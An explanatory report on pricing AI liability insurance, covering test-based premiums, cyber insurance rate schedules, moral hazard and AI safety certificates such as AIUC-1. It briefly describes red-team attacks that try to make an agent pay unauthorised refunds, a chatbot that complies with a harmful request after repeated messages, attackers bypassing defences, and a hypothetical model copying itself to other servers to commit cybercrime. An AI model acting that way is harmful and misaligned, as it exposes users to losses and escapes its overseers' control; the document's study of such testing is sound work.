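*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied a version of the method to 648 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over about 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. Even after that much driving, each city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of every city's estimate came from elsewhere. Estimates that borrowed from other cities predicted crashes far better than estimates from each city alone.

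Over 116 million miles, the cars averaged about 5.6 crashes per million miles. If one city averaged only 4, giving its own record a weight of 0.46 would produce an estimate of about 4.9, and a weight of 0.12 would produce about 5.4. The city would get only partial credit for its good record.

The method also assumes that the risk stays roughly the same while the insurer collects data. The risk from human drivers changes slowly, but Jang points out that each software release can suddenly change a driverless car's risk. Waymo's software, for example, carried a different risk in mid-2023 than in mid-2024. Jang's model therefore includes a separate term for each software version, so that older data remain useful.

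Chatbots and agents change faster than insurers can collect claims data on them. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the insurer discards the older data, the customer's record, which would otherwise earn a weight of three-quarters after three years, never earns more than one-fifth. The group average is out of date too, because the other customers have also changed models.

Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete without help has doubled in four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. They add that claims can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. There is also very little claims data for AI agents, and Xu and colleagues found no completed claims histories on which to test their method.

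### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use simulated tests until claims data improve. In a *performance evaluation*, testers give the AI system the kind of work it will do for the customer and count how often it fails. The tests examine the customer's current system, whereas past claims involve other companies' older systems. They can also distinguish between two products built on the same model when only one has strong safeguards. AIUC, which led the report, would gain if insurers accepted such tests in place of claims data.

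Ordinary benchmarks give every model the same fixed tasks. Trout and colleagues consider them suitable for comparing models and spotting trends, but not for pricing one customer's system.

To turn a test score into an expected loss, an insurer first multiplies the error rate by the customer's yearly use to get the number of errors. It then multiplies that number by the share of errors likely to lead to a claim, and by the average cost of a claim.

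In this invented example, a company's customer-service chatbot handles 2,000,000 conversations a year, and tests find a serious error in 0.1 per cent of them. The insurer assumes that one in every 1,000 serious errors leads to a claim, and that a claim costs it $20,000 on average. It multiplies the expected cost of claims by 1.25 to allow for correlated losses, and sets the premium so that 62.5 per cent of it covers the result. The system and sector adjustments are both 1, so they don't affect the premium. The second column shows the same chatbot with controls that cut serious errors by a quarter.

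| Step | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Serious errors | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Expected claims | 2 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss at $20,000 a claim | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| After the 1.25 loading | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| Premium, after dividing by 0.625 | $80,000 | $60,000 |

The controls cut the company's premium by $20,000 a year, or 25 per cent. This discount equals the percentage fall in errors because every step in the table is a multiplication.

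### How much the example depends on its assumptions

The estimate of one claim per 1,000 errors is the least reliable number. Testing can measure how many answers are wrong, but not how many customers will notice, suffer a loss and pursue a claim. If the true rate is one claim per 500 errors, the insurer that charged $80,000 should expect four claims totaling $80,000, which would leave nothing for expenses or correlated losses.

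The discount is sensitive to other assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Premium without controls | Premium with controls | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $80,000 | $60,000 | 25% |
| One claim per 500 errors | $160,000 | $120,000 | 25% |
| The charge for correlated loss stays at $10,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 | 20% |
| $14,000 of the insurer's costs are fixed | $80,000 | $64,375 | about 20% |
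| The controls prevent only a tenth of claims | $80,000 | $72,000 | 10% |

In the fourth row, the insurer's other costs and profit take 20 per cent of the premium. In the last row, the controls cut errors by a quarter, but they mostly prevent minor mistakes, so most of the errors that people sue over remain. An insurer that bases its discount on the test score would then give up more in premium than it saves in claims.

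Small tests can also mislead by chance. Suppose the 0.1 per cent error rate came from 10 serious errors in 10,000 test conversations. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent, which would put the premium between about $38,000 and $147,000. To show reliably that the controls had cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.075 per cent, the insurer would need roughly 220,000 test conversations with the controls and as many without.

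Scores also vary with the choice of questions, the evaluator, the model version and the setting, according to the Insurance Thought Leadership commentary. Trout and colleagues note that a chatbot that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the tenth message, so a test of single questions can make it look safer than it is. They want insurers to require regular retesting, and some standards already call for it every quarter. Retesting helps with new model versions, but a premium fixed for a year still will not reflect changes to the system during that year.

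Red-team results are even harder to convert into a probability. If testers succeed in 2 of 100 attacks, the insurer learns something about the system's weaknesses but not how many criminals will attack it. Trout and colleagues therefore use red teaming mainly to estimate how bad a loss could be, and ordinary performance tests to estimate how often losses occur.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that current evaluations are unfit for underwriting. The broker objected that benchmarks score models on fixed tasks and do not fully show how they behave in use, according to Global Reinsurance. Gallagher Re wants tests with realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, repeated as suppliers update their models, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Trout and colleagues propose a similar method, so the two disagree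 mainly about whether it is ready.

Some models are also closed to outside testers. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected users, and that Gallagher Re asks how insurers can price the risk of a model they cannot examine independently. An insurer can still test a customer's finished product, but it will find it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the product or from the underlying model. Only failures in the underlying model are likely to affect many customers at once.

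Another problem, according to Proeve, is that the companies that test AI systems for insurance often sell the insurance as well. The insurer Beazley backs AIUC's policies, so it has a reason to check the tests. Insurers may also prefer not to examine customers too closely. Proeve, a former executive at a cyber insurance company, says that an insurer can face a claim itself if it finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it. The commentary calls for an independent body to produce evidence for underwriters, as credit rating agencies do for lenders.

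Proeve has not seen anyone publicly demonstrate every step from a test signal to a price. Without that, an insurer can use a score to rank customers, and may reasonably charge the worst more than the best, but it has no good basis for saying that a certain score should change the premium by exactly 25 per cent.

### How cyber insurers wrote security into their rates

Cyber insurers faced a similar shortage of data, and their pricing is easier to study because insurers in the admitted market must file their prices with state regulators. They usually file a *rate schedule*, which shows how facts about a customer change the premium. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) examined 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dating from 2007 to 2017, and found 69 different rate schedules.

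Of the 69 schedules, 19 used a flat rate, four of them with a basic adjustment for hazard. Another 11 started from the customer's size and adjusted for things such as industry, claims history and the amount of cover. The remaining 39, or 57 per cent, also used the customer's answers to security questions.

*The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) reproduces a schedule that sets base rates by revenue. A shop with revenue of $50 million starts from a base rate of $5,225 for $1 million of cover. Choosing a $25,000 deductible multiplies this by 0.95. The factors for the limit and the industry are both 1, so the premium is $4,964. A shop with revenue of $10 million or less starts from $1,914.

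Insurers also adjust premiums based on answers to security questions. One California insurer asked whether the customer had an information security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. The insurer multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 for two yeses, 0.95 to 1.05 for one, and 1.10 to 1.20 for none. On a base rate of $5,000, a company would pay $4,000 to $4,500 with two yeses and $5,500 to $6,000 with none. The insurer could then apply other factors for the type of data the company held, its payment card controls and its past claims.

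Company size usually mattered more. In one schedule from the slides, the base rate rose from $5,000 for companies with up to $100 million in assets to $45,000 for companies with up to $100 billion.

Insurers based their precise-looking factors on little evidence. In the 56 filings that explained their prices, Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers had relied on outside surveys, copied competitors, borrowed figures from other kinds of insurance or used their underwriters' judgement. The researchers' slides summarise one insurer's explanation, that it had studied its main competitors' rates, as "We're using someone else's guess." One insurer could give no weight to its own claims record because it had received no claims in three years. Another based its claims trend on ten years of claims against people who manage other people's money.

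Insurance professionals told the researchers that copying competitors' prices was common and appropriate. Copying lets a new insurer with no claims history learn from companies that have one. But if the first company guessed, its rivals may repeat its mistake, and similar prices across the market can make the guess look well supported.

The security questions also tended to ask whether a document existed rather than what it contained. Only one questionnaire mentioned an ISO standard, and only one asked how much the company spent on security. A company with an independent certificate would therefore often have had nowhere to mention it, though an underwriter could still have considered it.

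Woods and colleagues examined 26 rate schedules in California and found that underwriters could set many of the adjustment factors at their discretion, often anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25. Each insurer also defined its security factors differently, so the researchers could not compare how much the same safeguard changed premiums at different insurers. Discretion lets underwriters reward unusually good security that application forms don't cover, but it also means that a company deciding whether to buy a safeguard cannot look up the saving in advance. Romanosky and colleagues likewise argue that without transparent prices, managers cannot use insurance to choose which security measures to adopt.

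Several years later, Romanosky (2022) argued in *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, a presentation to a US government advisory council, that insurers still did not know which security controls reduce risk most. Romanosky proposed matching the security answers on application forms to later claims to find out which controls companies with fewer breaches had in place. AI insurers could prepare for the same analysis now by storing every customer's test scores in a form that they can later match to claims.

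### What most AI buyers pay for now

The specialist insurers use different kinds of evidence to set prices. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and AIUC puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks. Testudo starts from lawsuits over AI. Cowbell, which mainly sells cyber insurance, added AI factors to its cyber rating method in July 2026.

A Gallagher Re executive quoted by The Royal Gazette described a choice between using lawsuits to estimate how often claims occur and what they cost, and connecting to customers' AI systems to stress-test them. Lawsuits show what real claims cost, which tests cannot do, but they involve older systems and reveal little about a new customer's safeguards. An insurer that prices from lawsuits alone can charge a bank more than a florist, but it cannot tell which of two banks has the safer chatbot.

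These specialists are a small exception. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial", and insurers still price standard technology policies, a much larger market, by revenue and headcount rather than by how the AI behaves.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether this changes, because RAND found no standalone AI policy in the admitted market, and insurers outside that market need not publish their rate schedules. Researchers therefore cannot yet repeat the cyber study for specialist AI cover, and a buyer who wants to know how much a certificate would save has to ask for one quote with it and one without.

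## When a discount is large enough to change behaviour

A company with both quotes knows how much the certificate would save on its premium, but not yet whether the certificate is worth buying. If the company cares only about its average costs, it will get certified when:

*yearly cost of certification < premium saved + uninsured losses avoided + profit from contracts the certificate wins*

The yearly cost includes the audit fee, staff time and any safeguards the standard requires. Uninsured losses are the incident costs that the company bears itself, such as the deductible, anything above the policy limit, and business lost when customers leave. The last term counts only the profit on contracts that the company would lose without the certificate.

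The chatbot company in the pricing example paid a premium of $80,000 without its controls and $60,000 with them. Suppose that certification costs it $50,000 a year and that the controls prevent $10,000 of uninsured losses. The discount and the avoided losses together save $30,000, so the company has to earn the other $20,000 from extra sales, which at a profit margin of 10 per cent means selling $200,000 more a year. One large customer that insists on the certificate might be enough. A company that sells to households who have never heard of the standard will probably stay uncertified, even if its insurer has priced the controls correctly.

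The $50,000 and the $10,000 are both assumptions, but cyber claims allow a rough check of the second. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a Geneva Association report (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), puts the average payout at close to 70 per cent of what an incident costs a small or medium-sized company. At that ratio, controls that save the insurer $10,000 in claims save the company only about $4,300 in losses that insurance would not have covered, and contracts would have to bring in nearly $26,000.

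The calculation also depends on company size, because a small company pays a lower premium but may not pay much less for its audit. In the table, certification costs $50,000 throughout, and uninsured losses rise in line with the premium.

| Premium without certificate | Saved at a 25% discount | Uninsured losses avoided | Profit needed from contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $42,500 |
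| $80,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $160,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | None |

On these figures, certification pays for itself, even if it brings in no new contracts, once the premium passes about $133,000. Many companies pay much less. Trout puts the usual price of insurance against technology errors at 0.3 to 3 per cent of the limit, so $5 million of cover costs $15,000 to $150,000 a year. A 25 per cent discount would save $3,750 to $37,500.

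Pain and Romanosky doubt that a company would change its security to save $10,000 on a cyber insurance policy with a $100,000 limit, especially if the required investment costs $100,000. Even if the company pays only once, it needs the same discount for ten years to recover the money, and the insurer sets a new price every year. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, has no obvious reason to understate what discounts can do.

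A discount can also reward companies for safeguards they would have adopted anyway. Suppose $20,000 of the chatbot company's $50,000 is for the controls and $30,000 is for the audit. Without a certificate, the company would not install the controls, because they would save it only $10,000 in uninsured losses. If the controls cost $8,000, it would install them anyway, and the discount would only help to pay for the audit. The discount therefore adds safety only where the safeguards cost more than the uninsured losses they prevent, and the premium saving and the contracts make up the difference.

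### The ceiling on the discount

An insurer could try to close the gap with a larger discount, but competition limits its size. If the discount exceeds what certification saves the insurer, the insurer loses money on certified customers. It would have to recover the loss by overcharging uncertified customers, and a rival could then win those customers with a lower price.

Certified customers save an insurer money mainly through lower claims. In the chatbot example, the discount is $20,000, but expected claims fall by only $10,000. The other $10,000 comes from the pricing formula, which also cuts the charge for correlated losses by $2,500 and the allowance for expenses and profit by $7,500. The insurer can actually save these amounts too. In a model where insurance is costly, Franzoni (2026) finds that the efficient standard of care depends partly on the insurer's *loading*, the amount it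 charges on top of expected claims. But if the insurer spends as much on staff, testing and capital for a certified customer as for any other, it can afford to give back only the $10,000 saved on claims. Contracts would then have to supply $30,000.

An insurer can offer a discount larger than the fall in a customer's own claims if that customer's precaution also protects the insurer's other customers. In their Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue give this as one reason for the 20 per cent discount for LoJack. Thieves cannot tell which cars carry the hidden transmitter, so each transmitter also deters thefts of other cars. Most safeguards on a chatbot, by contrast, protect only the people who use it. But an audit that found a flaw in a widely used model could help the insurer's other customers, if the insurer were free to warn them.

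New insurers may also offer discounts above the ceiling for a while. Trout notes that insurers entering a competitive market sometimes charge too little, to win customers and collect claims data. A company that buys safeguards because of such a discount may lose it at renewal.

The ceiling on the discount depends on the difference in claims between certified and uncertified customers, whatever causes it. If the companies that get certified were already more careful, an insurer can profitably charge them less even if the audit changed nothing about how they work.

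### Harm that earns no discount

The ceiling leaves out much of the harm that the controls prevent. The chatbot's controls prevent 500 serious errors a year but an average of only half a claim. If each error costs the customer $50 on average, the controls prevent $25,000 of harm to customers and $10,000 of claims each year, and only the claims affect the premium.

The law also leaves some victims with nobody to sue. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections, which is unlikely to lead to a liability claim. This reduces the incentive, because most of the incidents in the database that RAND examined involved misinformation or deepfakes. Weil adds that safety research is a public good, since rivals can use the results without paying. An insurer will reward a company for reducing its own claims, but has little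 reason to reward it for a discovery that makes competitors safer.

Where the law requires only reasonable care, a company that exceeds the legal standard may earn no further discount. Courts often judge reasonable care by industry practice, so a company that follows that practice will win many of the cases against it. Further safeguards would prevent injuries but few successful claims. Trout therefore expects insurers to offer little for care well above the legal standard, and thinks they are more likely to bring careless companies up to industry practice than to improve the practice itself. Under *strict liability*, where the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, preventing any injury avoids a potential claim.

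Policy limits also reduce the discount an insurer can offer for preventing large losses. Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, and a safeguard halves that chance. The safeguard prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year. If the policy's limit is $1 million, the safeguard saves the insurer only $500 a year, so the discount can reflect only a twentieth of the benefit.

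### Why cover weakens care

A liable company needs a discount only because insurance removes some of its reason to be careful. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed this moral hazard separately for insurers that can observe a customer's care and insurers that cannot. To show the difference, let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that spending, and *h* the harm the accident does.

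1. Without insurance, the company's average cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. It keeps spending until one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm.
2. With cover of *q* at a fixed premium *F*, the average cost is *x* + *F* + *p*(*x*)(*h* − *q*). Care now saves the company money only on the uncovered part, *h* − *q*. With full cover nothing is uncovered, so the company spends nothing on care.
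3. If the insurer can observe the care and charges the expected loss, the premium is *p*(*x*)*q*. The average cost becomes *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* + *p*(*x*)(*h* − *q*), which equals *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

The last expression equals the first, so a perfectly accurate discount only restores the incentive the company had before it bought insurance.

Real discounts are less accurate, but a rough one can be enough to make a cheap and effective safeguard worthwhile. In the example from the first section, Shavell's business can spend $1,000 to cut its expected harm by $3,000. If it bears a tenth of every loss, the precaution saves it $300 directly and saves the insurer $2,700. The business recovers its cost if the insurer passes on $700, or about 26 per cent of its saving. If the precaution cost $2,500, the insurer would have to pass on $2,200, or more than 80 per cent. The discount therefore has to be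 much more accurate when a safeguard is only just worth its cost.

### Deductibles, monitoring and conditions

Insurers can encourage precautions without an auditor by leaving part of each loss with the customer. Shavell illustrates the trade-off with a risk-averse owner who has $150,000 and values each extra dollar a little less than the one before. Full cover without the precaution leaves this owner with $140,000 whatever happens. With $60,000 of cover, the owner takes the precaution but still risks losing $40,000. By Shavell's figures, this gamble is worth as much to the owner as about $141,800 for certain, so the owner prefers partial cover.

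With the same figures, a certificate might add little. If the insurer could see the precaution, it would charge $7,000 for full cover, the precaution would cost $1,000, and the owner would keep $142,000 for certain. That is only about $200 better than partial cover. A certificate would be worth more to an owner who dislikes risk more, or to one whose customers demand a high limit and so rule out partial cover.

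In practice, people often refuse to keep a large share of the risk. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that doctors typically carried almost complete cover, contrary to the theory. Danzon attributes this to courts' mistakes about negligence, which lead careful doctors to want both compensation and a legal defence. If a doctor pays part of the damages, the insurer also has less reason to fight the case. AI companies have similar reasons to want full cover, since courts have decided few cases about what careful use of AI requires.

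*Monitoring* lets the insurer see how careful a customer is during the policy as well as at the start. Trout cites a study of US drivers who let their insurer track their driving for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers, and became 30 per cent safer still. This is unusually direct evidence that a discount can change behaviour, but driving more gently takes almost no effort, whereas a company may have to rebuild part of its product. Pain and Romanosky report that cyber insurance customers also worry that the information they share will affect their future prices and cover.

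Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that checking safeguards only after a loss is far cheaper than inspecting every applicant, because few customers make a claim. They acknowledge that an insurer may ask deliberately vague questions so it can later accuse the customer of a false answer and refuse to pay.

Insurance causes more carelessness in some markets than in others. Trout cites strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. For cyber insurance, a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, summarised in Pain and Romanosky's report, found no sign that companies became riskier after buying cover. That is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a cyberattack also hurts the insured company, and moral hazard is typically greater when the victim is someone else.

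### When insurers refuse cover

The threat of refusal has less effect on a company that has less need for insurance. The chatbot company in the example pays $80,000 a year for cover against expected claims of $40,000. If the insurer refuses to cover it and its customers don't mind, the company will be $40,000 a year better off on average, though more exposed to a bad year. The threat of refusal will therefore not persuade it to spend $50,000 on a certificate.

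Suppose instead that the company's customers require it to have insurance, and that their contracts earn it $150,000 a year after the premium. If insurers refused to cover the company without the certificate, it would lose that income, so the certificate is clearly worth its $50,000 cost. The $20,000 discount alone fell well short of that cost.

Refusing to cover uncertified companies works only if other insurers refuse too. If a rival would cover an uncertified company for $100,000, the company can keep its contracts by paying $20,000 more than before, so the refusal has the same effect as a $20,000 price increase. The certification requirement is strongest while few insurers offer AI cover and most ask for the same evidence, and it weakens as soon as one stops asking.

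Cyber insurers turn some companies away. Pain and Romanosky's report describes how Allianz declined to cover a financial company with weak protection for its network and devices, and an airport that allowed people to log in remotely with only a password. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 96 per cent of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. A Sophos survey found that 76 per cent had invested in their defences to apply for cover. Delinea and Sophos both sell security products, and their surveys cannot show how many of these investments companies would have made anyway. Still, the figures are consistent with companies responding strongly when they might be refused cover.

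Insurers can also offer less cover instead of refusing a customer or raising the price. Ning examined policies that a large US broker sold between 2019 and 2022, and found that customers' security scores had no meaningful effect on premiums. The insurers mostly controlled their risk by capping cover, particularly for large companies. For a vendor whose biggest customer demands $5 million of cover, an offer of $2 million is as bad as a refusal. A certificate that persuades the insurer to raise the limit could therefore help the vendor more than one that lowers the premium.

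The wording of the customer's contract also matters. Pain and Romanosky observe that some companies buy cyber insurance only because a contract requires it. These companies have an incentive to choose the cheapest policy that satisfies the contract, which may come from the insurer that asks the fewest questions. A customer that wants safer AI therefore has to name the certificate or safeguards in the contract, which then provides an incentive even if the insurer doesn't.

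### The debate over regulation by insurance

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers make their customers safer. The best-known case that they do is Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which argues that private insurers could outperform the government at creating incentives for safe behaviour.

The argument that insurers can make their customers safer is partly about motive and partly about knowledge. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps more of it for every loss the customer avoids. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. As for knowledge, a company knows which precautions it has taken, but often not how much each one reduces its risk. The insurer has seen the losses of many similar companies and can price the difference, much as a pollution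 tax puts a price on emissions.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. Insurers adjust each employer's premium to its own record of injuries, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. But an AI company that expects two claims a year gives its insurer much less data for setting a premium than an employer with many injuries does. Sharkey (2012), in *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, welcomed their argument but noted that it included "claims that still await empirical testing".

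Kenneth Abraham and Sharkey expect the worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated, but Abraham is more sceptical that insurance will improve safety. With Daniel Schwarcz, he argues that insurers' efforts against moral hazard mostly just repair the damage that insurance itself causes. Trout reports their main reasons for expecting insurers to do little more. If an insurer spends $30,000 on making a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the following year. The customer may also decide it is now safe enough to go without insurance. And when a precaution protects the neighbours, other insurers get part of the benefit.

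The two sides partly answer different questions. Ben-Shahar and Logue mostly compare insurers with regulators and courts, which may know less and have weaker reasons to find out. Abraham and Schwarcz compare an insured company with the same company uninsured. An insurer can do better than a government inspector and still leave its customers less careful than if they had to pay for every accident themselves. For AI safety, the second comparison is the harder test, and the algebra of moral hazard suggests that an accurate discount can at best make a company as careful as it would be without insurance.

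### Trout's test

Trout's framework explains when insurance can make companies more careful than they would be without it. Moral hazard reduces their care, while insurers can increase it by setting prices, inspecting companies and refusing cover. The result is a *net regulatory effect* if the increase is larger than the reduction, and a *net hazard effect* if it is smaller.

Suppose an industry that spends the efficient amount on safety scores 100. An industry that scores 60 without insurance might fall to 45 once insured, but rise to 75 if its insurer is strict. An industry that scores 95 without insurance might fall to 85 once insured, or to 93 if its insurer is strict. A strict insurer raises the first industry's score and slightly lowers the second's, because the first had far more room for improvement.

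Companies may start with a low score because they own too little to pay for the harm they could cause, or because they expect the government to rescue them. Their managers may also underrate rare disasters, or expect to have left before one happens. Risk-based premiums can help with some of these failings, because they make a company pay this year for the risk of a disaster that might be twenty years away. Such premiums do not help when companies neglect safety because they are racing for customers. Trout notes that a fair premium leaves these companies with the same choice as before, since it only replaces the expected cost of accidents with an equal premium. To change that choice, the insurer has to do some of the safety work itself, for example by paying for research or enforcing a common code.

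### Where ordinary AI products fall

Trout sorts accidents by who gets hurt and how badly, and gives AI examples of each.

| | The victim is a customer | The victim is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer acts on faulty advice from an AI model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material |
| Rare, and over $100 million | A coding agent's bug shuts down systems at many companies | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

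Most AI products that companies now insure, such as customer-service chatbots, belong in the top row, and many of their accidents belong in the top left. Trout expects insurers to make little difference there. Customers who get bad answers complain, leave and tell others, so the vendor already has reasons to improve its product besides the threat of lawsuits. Insurance can't weaken or strengthen those reasons much. Outsiders have no such influence because they never chose the product, so liability and the insurer's response to it matter more to them.

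Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Trout reports that insurance sometimes made companies more careless about frequent, minor pollution, and at best slightly more careful. It made companies safer when the risk was oil spills or leaking storage tanks. The comparison with AI is loose, since a tank is much easier to inspect than a language model. But Trout's conclusion runs against the interests of AIUC, Trout's employer, which sells cover for ordinary AI agents.

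How much an insurer achieves also depends on the customers, the risk and the market. The last column compares Trout's conditions with the AI policies now on sale.

| | Insurers prevent more losses when | AI product policies now |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A few large companies can supply detailed records | Many buyers are small or medium-sized |
| Law | Liability is strict, clear and stable | Courts and legislatures are still deciding who pays |
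| Policy size | The limit is above roughly $100 million | The largest advertised limits are about $50 million |
| Insurer | It specialises in the risk, or its customers own it | A few specialists, but general insurers sell most technology cover |
| Competition | The insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | A rival can take over a customer that another insurer made safer |

Insurers that specialise in one kind of risk are the best reason to expect more than this table suggests, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that they can be good at reducing losses. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs its own nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and sets premiums partly by what its inspectors find. It also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so its customers cannot switch to a less demanding insurer.

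Trout does find three ways insurers can clearly help with product accidents. They can fund safety research that has high upfront costs and also benefits rivals, and they can get companies to act together when one company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. But Trout warns that insurers seldom cooperate on such work. Insurers can also help a careful company prove that its product is safe. Makers tend to take less care when buyers have trouble judging a product's safety, and a company choosing between two chatbots can rarely tell which is safer. Buyers have reason to believe an insurer that has examined a product and will pay if it fails, so a certificate backed in this way helps a careful vendor win business from a careless one. In the chatbot company's calculation, this benefit counts as profit from contracts, which had to supply the last $20,000.

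## What AI safety certificates test and how insurers use them

What a customer or an insurer can learn from a certificate depends on what the auditor examined. Some auditors examine only how a company manages its AI, including who is responsible for it, what the company's policies require and whether staff keep records. Others also test the AI itself by sending it thousands of awkward or malicious requests and counting the failures. A company with good procedures can pass a management audit even if its chatbot often gives wrong answers.

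### Four standards

Trout and colleagues compare four standards for companies that build products on language models, including AIUC's own. Some of the co-authors work at AIUC and tried to limit this conflict of interest by judging every standard on the same points. The other co-authors take no position on the merits of AIUC's standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office, the US body with the same initials that is behind the AI exclusions. An outside certifier audits how a company manages AI in general. Certification runs on a three-year cycle with a smaller check every year, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs. More than 200 organisations held the certificate by December 2025, according to Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001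 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025).

The AI Risk Management Framework is free guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Nobody issues certificates for it, so a company can only state that it follows the framework.

STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It covers language-model systems and gives detailed technical instructions, mostly about cybersecurity. AIUC-1 is even narrower, covering AI agents that businesses deploy but not the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud computing. Limebear counts 51 requirements and 130 controls in AIUC-1. Of the controls, 65 are mandatory, and whether the rest apply depends on what the agent does.

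| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| What auditors examine | A company's management of AI | Nothing, because it is guidance | Controls on language-model systems, mainly for security | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Required test score | None, though companies must test | None, though NIST recommends testing | None, though companies must test | Yes |
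| How often the publisher revises it | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Every quarter |

Trout and colleagues explain the difference a test score makes by comparing two car inspections. One checks whether the car has brakes, and the other tests whether it stops within a set distance. For an AI agent, the equivalent questions are whether it has a defence against attacks and how many attacks get through.

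### What each standard requires about false answers

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts, which engineers call *hallucination*. Air Canada's chatbot did this when it invented a refund policy. Suppose another airline wants to prevent the same mistake and works through the standards one by one.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucination. Its closest control, 6.2.4, requires the airline to define and document how it checks that its AI systems work. The airline chooses the method, so it could have an employee read a sample of conversations each month.

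NIST calls the problem "confabulation" in a supplement on generative AI and recommends technical measures against it, but the airline does not have to adopt them. STAR for AI has a general control for invalid output, AIS-09, which covers false answers but does not prescribe a remedy.

AIUC-1 requires the airline to install specific safeguards. Trout and colleagues give two examples: citations that the customer can see, and a filter that checks each answer against the airline's own documents. According to *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' copy of the requirement, outside experts must then test for false answers at least every three months, and the airline must keep records of their qualifications and independence. The certificate depends on the test results.

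ISO/IEC 42001 applies to almost any company and rarely needs rewriting. AIUC-1 is stricter, but Trout and colleagues concede that it is also more burdensome and "something of a moving target". Two companies that earned AIUC-1 certificates nine months apart may have passed different tests, so an insurer comparing them also needs to know when each was certified.

The required score is also less informative than it sounds. Trout and colleagues' comparison gives no figure for the required score. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that much of the standard is about disclosure, so that a hospital and a shop can each decide whether the results are good enough for them. An insurer would learn more from the failure rates in the audit report than from the certificate.

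### One AIUC-1 audit from start to certificate

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, describes a hypothetical agent that might pay an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. An audit of that agent would start with a document review, in which AIUC compares the company's public information with the standard and then goes through the requirements with the company row by row. Kvist told the podcast that AIUC can do this review within 24 hours and that it determines the price.

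The host, Nathan Labenz, an AIUC investor, suggested that the yearly price is five to six figures in dollars, and Kvist agreed that this was broadly right. The chatbot company in the earlier example paid $50,000, which is within that range.

For the refund agent, the company would show which payment tools the agent may use, what limits apply to its transactions, and that the system records every tool use. AIUC treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplementary control in this example, so a company could earn the certificate without it.

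The company then closes any gaps. AIUC's largest customer at the time of the interview had thousands of employees and needed only a few hours from its engineers or security team. The smallest had two or three employees when it started, and AIUC had to help it build the safeguards.

The next step is simulated attacks, which AIUC bases on real incidents and research on how AI systems fail. Testers would try to make the refund agent pay without authority, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job. AI also runs and analyses the roughly 5,000 tests, and people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

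Kvist said some types of attack succeed up to 25 per cent of the time in the first round. The company being tested then adds a filter or a monitoring tool, AIUC attacks again, and the failure rate often drops by 90 per cent, which would reduce a rate of 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent. These are AIUC's figures for its own service, based on attacks it chose.

Labenz questioned such figures by citing a paper in which Nicholas Carlini, Sander Schulhoff and others tested defences against human attackers who could change their methods. The attackers got past essentially all the defences. The 2.5 per cent therefore measures how well the agent resists AIUC's tests, and a determined thief who can keep trying may do much better. Kvist accepted that there is no neat rule for when to stop testing, and said customers ultimately decide how much assurance to pay for.

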